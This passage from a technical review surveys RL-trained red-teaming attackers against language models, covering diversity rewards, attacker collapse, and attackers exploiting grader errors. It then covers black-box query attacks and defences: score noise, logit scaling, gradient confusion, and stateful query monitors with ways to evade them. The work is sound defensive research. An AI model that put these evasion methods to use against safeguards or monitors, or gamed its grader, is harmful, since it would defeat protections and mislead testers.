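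*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on the meaning of past questions encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

### Rewarding different attempts at the same goal

Beutel and colleagues split the task in two. A language model first generates many different goals, each with its own question for the grader, and the attacker then learns to achieve them. This adds variety of subject, but the attacker can still use the same trick for every goal. In multi-step training, it therefore makes several attempts at each goal and earns a reward for differing from its most similar earlier attempt:

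$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t < T}\, \text{sim}(p_t, p_T),$$

where $p_T$ is the new attempt. In one version, they remove the part of each embedding that describes the goal before measuring similarity, so only a change of style earns the reward.

The rewards for success and variety are multiplied instead of added. An attempt that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for variety therefore earns 0.09, while one that scores 0.5 on both earns 0.25. If the rewards were added, both attempts would earn 1.

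Beutel and colleagues tested how well the attackers could provoke unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. The table gives averages over three training runs. They used a general moderation classifier to judge whether an attack succeeded, while the last column uses the grader for the assigned goal.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety | Met its assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | not reported |
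| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0% |
| Novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 1% |
| Goal-specific rewards, one step | 89% | 0.11 | 15% |
| Goal-specific rewards, multi-step | 86% | 0.15 | 3% |

Multi-step training lowered the success rate by ten percentage points but made the attacks much more varied. The attacker met its assigned goal only 3% of the time, because it mostly learned to satisfy the moderation classifier, which supplied half of the success reward. In another task, where the whole success reward came from a grader for the goal, the multi-step attackers met 35% to 42% of their goals.

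The average distance between attacks can also mislead as a measure of variety. Suppose an attacker submits two texts four times each, and the two texts are 0.8 apart. The average distance between pairs of these eight attacks is 0.46. Eight different attacks that are all 0.4 apart average only 0.40, although they are far more varied. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) therefore groups similar successful attacks into clusters and counts the clusters.

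That work also belongs to a family of methods that try to make the attacker choose each attack in proportion to its reward. The attacker would then use attacks graded 0.9 and 0.8 almost equally often. *Active Attacks* (2025) argues for this kind of sampling because maximising the reward exploits only a few types of attack. *DiveR-CT* objects that this sampling gives the attacker no incentive to look for types it hasn't found yet.

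### Tracing the collapse

Attackers still lose diversity with newer models and training methods. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B against a smaller defender that also learned from the attacks. The attacker's only reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. After 24 updates and nearly 37,000 training attacks per run, the average distance between attacks on the same task had fallen to 61% to 63% of its original value in all three runs. In two runs the distance first rose well above its original value, so a short test could have missed the decline.

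Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then tested whether the attacker loses variety because the defender learns to block some attacks. Variety fell faster when the defender didn't learn. After 12 updates, the attacker had kept 50% of its variety against a fixed defender and 89% against a learning one. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. Part of this fall reflects longer attacks, and each condition had only one run.

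By the end, more than 80% of the attacks in both conditions began with the same four words. Against the learning defender, these succeeded about 62% of the time and the others about 52%, so the alternatives still worked. They disappeared because of how the attacker learns. Tava used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares each attack with others on the same task:

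$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the attack's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. Suppose 85% of the attacks in a group use the common opening. The average success rate is then about 60.5%, and the standard deviation is 0.49. On average, attacks with the opening get an advantage of (0.62 − 0.605) / 0.49 = 0.03, and the others get (0.52 − 0.605) / 0.49 = −0.17. Training therefore makes an attack that works half the time less likely, just because another works slightly more often. The averages Tava recorded late in training were similar, close to zero for the common opening and between −0.12 and −0.18 for the rest.

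### When the grader is wrong

A policy can also learn to exploit mistakes in the grading. Suppose one type of question causes real failures 40% of the time, while another gets harmless replies that the grader wrongly marks as failures 60% of the time. The policy will learn to ask the second type, and the tester will report a 60% success rate without finding any real failures. The grader may have looked accurate before training, when such questions were rare.

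Hong and colleagues' best-known result may include errors of this kind. They report 196 questions that drew toxic replies from LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model trained to avoid them. But the four replies they print as examples look odd or wrong rather than toxic. One is a polite explanation that a language model can't become a doctor, which the classifier gives a 94% probability of being toxic.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) examines grading errors in tests of a financial-services system. The researchers collected 274 cases in which the grader, Anthropic's large language model Opus 4.8, had recorded a success even though its own explanation suggested that the attack had missed its goal. One of the researchers reviewed the cases and found that all 274 grades were wrong. Because the researchers had selected suspicious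 cases, this result doesn't show how common such errors are. They also caution that a grading error doesn't prove that the attacker has learned to exploit it.

A specialised grader, Jev, rejected 223 of the 274 false successes (81%). But Jev also rejected about a third of all the successes Opus had recorded in a broader sample, so some of those correct rejections may just reflect its strictness. Another model, Laya, agreed with Opus 92% of the time after training on Opus's labels, so it may also repeat Opus's mistakes.

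Some errors come from the attack rather than the reply. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the attacker has to get a particular piece of personal data past a detector. An attack that omits the data will pass easily, but it doesn't show that the detector can be evaded, just as a malware file that no longer runs doesn't show that working malware can evade detection. Liu and colleagues therefore reward an attack only if it contains the data.

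A tester can also use a different grader for the final evaluation. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained attackers with grades from a language model, then tested them on new goals with separate detectors. The trained attackers still did better than the untrained model, so they had learned more than how to get high grades from the grader used in training.

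Checking a grader against human judgments helps, but a small sample can miss rare grading errors that a policy later learns to trigger often. *ARES* (2026) compared its grader with three human annotators on 100 randomly chosen outputs. The annotators agreed with every "safe" verdict and apparently with about 96% of the "unsafe" ones.

*AutoRISE* (2026) uses three graders from different companies and counts an attack as a success only if at least two agree. If each grader mistook 5% of harmless replies for successes and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on only 0.7% of them. The rate would stay at 5% if all three made the same mistakes, and an attacker trained on the majority's verdicts could learn to elicit those replies.

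## What happens when scores are noisy, hidden or monitored?

A score-based attack needs informative scores and answers to hundreds of similar queries. A service can therefore defend itself without replacing its model by altering the scores, returning only the label, or looking for runs of similar queries.

### Adding noise to the input

The random noise defence of Qin and colleagues adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before the model processes it. The attacker submits $x$ and gets the scores for $x + \nu v$, where $v$ is standard normal noise and $\nu$ sets its size. When a gradient estimator compares the scores of two nearby images, the difference comes partly from the attacker's change, of size $\mu$, and partly from the noise.

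The protection depends on $\nu/\mu$, the ratio of the noise to the attacker's step. For gradient estimation, Qin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of queries that grows with $(\nu/\mu + 0.71)^2$. Noise as large as the step raises the bound about sixfold, and noise ten times as large raises it about 230-fold. A higher upper bound doesn't prove that an attack needs more queries, but the experiments are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when the noise and the step were both 0.01, and it failed more often with smaller steps.

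In the main comparison, the attacker knew about the defence, chose the best step size and could average up to ten repeated queries. With $\nu = 0.02$, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.9% to 73.0%. Attack success rates fell from 98% to 46% for Bandits, from 97% to 69% for SignHunter and from 100% to 76% for NES. Square Attack still succeeded on 90% of the images, probably because its steps are so large that the noise matters little.

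Fine-tuning the model on noisy images lets the service use more noise. On CIFAR-10, this reduced Square Attack's success rate from 88% to 62%. Accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 93.6% for the weaker noise and 96.6% for the undefended model.

### Choosing between two words under noise

A service can add noise to the scores more easily than to the text, because it can't change a word slightly. It could replace words at random, but an attacker changes a whole word at each step, so random changes of a similar size would damage accuracy.

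Suppose the service adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. The attacker compares two substitutes that really lower the score by 0.30 and 0.28. The noise in the difference has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.071$, so the attacker picks the worse substitute with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.30 - 0.28}{0.071}\right) \approx 39\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the true drops are 0.30 and 0.10, the probability is only about 0.2%. The noise mostly causes mistakes that cost the attacker little.

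ZOO would do much worse. In the earlier example, it compared losses of 0.50003 and 0.49997. With the same noise added to each loss, it would get the sign of the slope right 50.03% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

An attacker can send the same input $n$ times and average the scores, which divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 queries per substitute, the chance of choosing the substitute with a drop of 0.28 over the one with a drop of 0.30 falls from 39% to 0.2%. But testing ten substitutes then takes 1,000 queries instead of ten, and the better choice increases the drop by only 0.02. ZOO would need about 3.8 million queries on each side to get the sign of its slope right 95% of the time.

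Averaging repeated queries can make an attack fail more often when queries are limited. Qin and colleagues tested averaging on ImageNet with fixed step sizes and a limit of 10,000 queries. Averaging ten queries cut Square Attack's failure rate from 35% to 17% but raised NES's from 76% to 78%, because NES could take only a tenth as many steps. A service could also defeat simple repetition by calculating the noise from the input, so that identical queries always get identical answers.

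### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues leave the input alone and multiply all the logits by a random number $m$, drawn afresh for each query. The ratio between the probabilities of any two classes then becomes

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

Because $m$ is positive, the classes keep their order and accuracy doesn't change, but the scores change a great deal. HiTANet gave the patient with 23 codes a 0.70 probability of heart failure. With $m$ between 0.5 and 10, the same record could score anywhere from 0.60 to above 0.999. With $m$ between 0.5 and 1,000, about 99% of the scores would be above 0.999, so the service would return little more than the label.

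Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, with a limit of 10,000 queries. These are the attacks' success rates:

| Defence | Change in accuracy (points) | NES | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, $\nu = 0.02$ | −2.1 | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 24.5% |
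| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 21.4% |

Against the wider range, Square Attack's successful attempts took only 14 queries on average. Most of them probably succeeded with the opening stripes or the first large squares, which depend little on the scores.

The defence makes the model's confidence less reliable. Calibration error measures the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised this error from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and to 4.5% with the wider one. Input noise raised it to 3.0% at $\nu = 0.01$ and to 4.5% at $\nu = 0.02$.

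The damage would probably be greater for a risk model. The CIFAR-10 model was 95.5% accurate and presumably confident about most images, so scaling could change only a few of its scores substantially. Patients' predicted risks are often closer to the middle of the range, where scaling can change them more. A hospital that treats any probability above 0.30 as positive would also have to apply that threshold before scaling, because doubling the logits turns 0.35 into 0.22.

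To test an attacker who knows about the defence, Dashtbani and colleagues let Square Attack average $k$ queries at every step. These are its success rates against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | $k = 1$ | $k = 5$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, $\nu = 0.02$ | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 84.9% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 74.1% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 73.2% |

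Logit scaling held up better than input noise throughout, but an attacker who used averaging still succeeded on almost three quarters of the images. Successful attacks with $k = 100$ took more than 2,000 queries on average, compared with fewer than 50 without averaging. These figures may understate what an informed attacker could do, because averaging was the only countermeasure tried against logit scaling, and it ignores the fact that all the logits share one multiplier.

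### Scores that point the wrong way

Averaging doesn't help against a distortion that stays the same, but an attacker may learn to work around it. An earlier defence called AAA alters the scores so that the loss appears to rise where it really falls. Dashtbani and colleagues raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 46% to 81% by making the attack reverse direction whenever it stopped making progress.

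The gradient confusion defence of Javeri and colleagues is also deterministic, but it works out a separate distortion for each input. The service knows its own model, so it can calculate the true gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$. It then looks for altered probabilities $\tilde p$ whose loss $\tilde L$ has a gradient pointing as far away from the true one as possible:

$$\min_{\tilde p}\; \langle \nabla L, \nabla \tilde L \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p - \tilde p\|_1 \le 0.5.$$

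The defence solves an approximate version of the problem because the exact one is too difficult. It never changes the top class, so accuracy stays the same, but each prediction takes about 15% longer.

With a limit of 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the success rate of Square Attack from 99% to 31%, Bandits from 98% to 28%, and SignHunter from 99% to 15%. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, it reduced Square Attack's success rate from 98% to 34%, but AAA reduced it further, to 27%.

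Javeri and colleagues report how far each defence moved the probabilities on ImageNet, but not calibration error. Gradient confusion moved them furthest, by an average $\ell_1$ distance of 0.58, which means about 0.29 of the total probability shifted from some classes to others. The average distance for logit scaling was 0.33.

The large changes to the scores may do more to stop the attacks than the misdirected gradient does, especially when an attack takes big steps. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle between the true and apparent gradients averaged about 25° to 28°. In theory, when the random steps are very small, an angle of 27° makes the attacker wrongly accept or reject at least 15% of proposals (27/180). But a direction 27° off still leads downhill and has a cosine of 0.89 with the true gradient, while NES succeeds with cosines of about 0.014.

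The tests with an informed attacker were also weak. On the vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded on 24% of images when it averaged ten queries and 30% when it switched directions, compared with 34% without adaptation. Averaging wastes queries because the defence returns the same output every time. An attack designed for gradient confusion might do much better.

Qin, Dashtbani, Javeri and their colleagues report tests only on images. Gradient confusion seems the least likely of the three to carry over to text, because nothing in its design ensures that the altered scores would favor the worse of two substitute words.

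### When only the label is left

Logit scaling and gradient confusion both preserve the predicted label, so they do little against a decision-based attacker, who uses only the label. Hiding the scores altogether also leaves the label visible.

Hiding the scores makes a saliency ranking impossible. In the review "The dull, tedious plot wastes a good cast", deleting any single word leaves the label at "negative", so every word looks equally unimportant. But the attacker can work backwards, as the Boundary Attack does with images. Suppose that replacing all six content words flips the label. The attacker then restores the original words one at a time and keeps each restoration that leaves the label wrong. This restores "plot", "wastes", "good" and "cast", but "dull" and "tedious" have to stay replaced. The search takes seven queries and finds the pair that TextFooler and PWWS both ranked too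 low.

The method must first find an altered text that fools the model. On a patient record with 85 codes, one pass takes at least 86 queries and may leave more than the five changes that MedAttacker allows. Trained policies such as RL-S2V and REPLICANT can attack new inputs without scores.

Hiding scores also has a drawback for honest users, because a doctor may need to know whether a patient's risk is 51% or 95%. Rounding the scores is a possible compromise. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) write in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that a service can easily stop score-based attacks by truncating the probabilities or adding noise to them. This is plausible for attacks that take tiny steps, but too optimistic for attacks that change words. Rounding to two decimal places erases the difference of 0.00006 that ZOO relies on, but an attacker who changes words can still tell a drop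 of 0.30 from one of 0.28.

### Watching for similar queries

An attack on one image sends hundreds of nearly identical copies of it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed detecting attacks by this pattern. Such a monitor stores past queries and compares each new one with them. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the service can reject the query or ban the account, as *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes.

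The 2019 monitor uses a neural network to measure similarity. According to *Blacklight* (2020), that monitor was practical only for small datasets, and it caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries because it cleared its memory after each detection. Blacklight instead cuts each image into small windows, converts each into a short code called a hash, and counts how many hashes match those of earlier queries. It compares queries across all users, so spreading an attack over several accounts doesn't hide it. The 2023 paper reports that defences of this kind have reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

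Honest users also send similar images. A surveillance camera, for example, may send thousands of almost identical frames. For this reason, *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises monitors that compare queries only in pairs. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second check, on how the model's scores develop over time. Unlike a camera, an attacker chooses each query in response to earlier scores. Their monitor detected all the attack sequences in their main test, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier monitor.

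That is a large improvement, but if attacks are rare, false alarms would still far outnumber them, as with Watson and Al Moubayed's detector for patient records. The second check also assumes that the scores of harmless frames are independent over time. This may not hold for ordinary video, because the scores could rise steadily as a person walks towards the camera.

Attackers who know about a monitor can try to make their queries look unrelated, so researchers also test monitors against such attempts. Noisy scores can make attacks easier to detect, because an attacker who averages out the noise has to send the same input repeatedly.

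### What counts as similar in a text or a record?

The monitors described above compare images. Two unrelated photographs rarely match in many places, but two customers may independently write "Great product, fast delivery". Shared words are also a poor guide to shared meaning. A measure based on meaning would group paraphrases together, but it might fail to link an attacker's queries when a substituted word changes the meaning.

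A patient's record is similar to its own earlier versions. If an attacker changes five codes in a record with 85 codes over 20 visits, 94% of the codes stay the same. If a hospital submits that record after visit 19 and again after visit 20, about 95% of the codes in the later version were already in the earlier one. A threshold on shared codes can't separate the attack from the hospital's routine use. MedAttacker begins by submitting the record up to each visit in turn, as a hospital would over the years.

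A monitor could check for changes to old visits, since a normal update adds codes at the end of a record, while an attack may alter earlier ones. It could also count queries. A hospital might query the model 20 times for a patient with 20 visits, whereas PWWS needs about 930 queries for an average heart-failure record. A limit on queries per patient would catch this without measuring similarity, if the service can link each query to a real patient. The limit would also work for any type of model, unlike Ye and colleagues' advice to use transformers.

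Watson and Al Moubayed's detector checks each record separately and does not track the sequence of queries. Combining it with a query limit could defend against both an attacker who searches by querying the hospital's own service and one who prepares the altered record elsewhere and submits it once.
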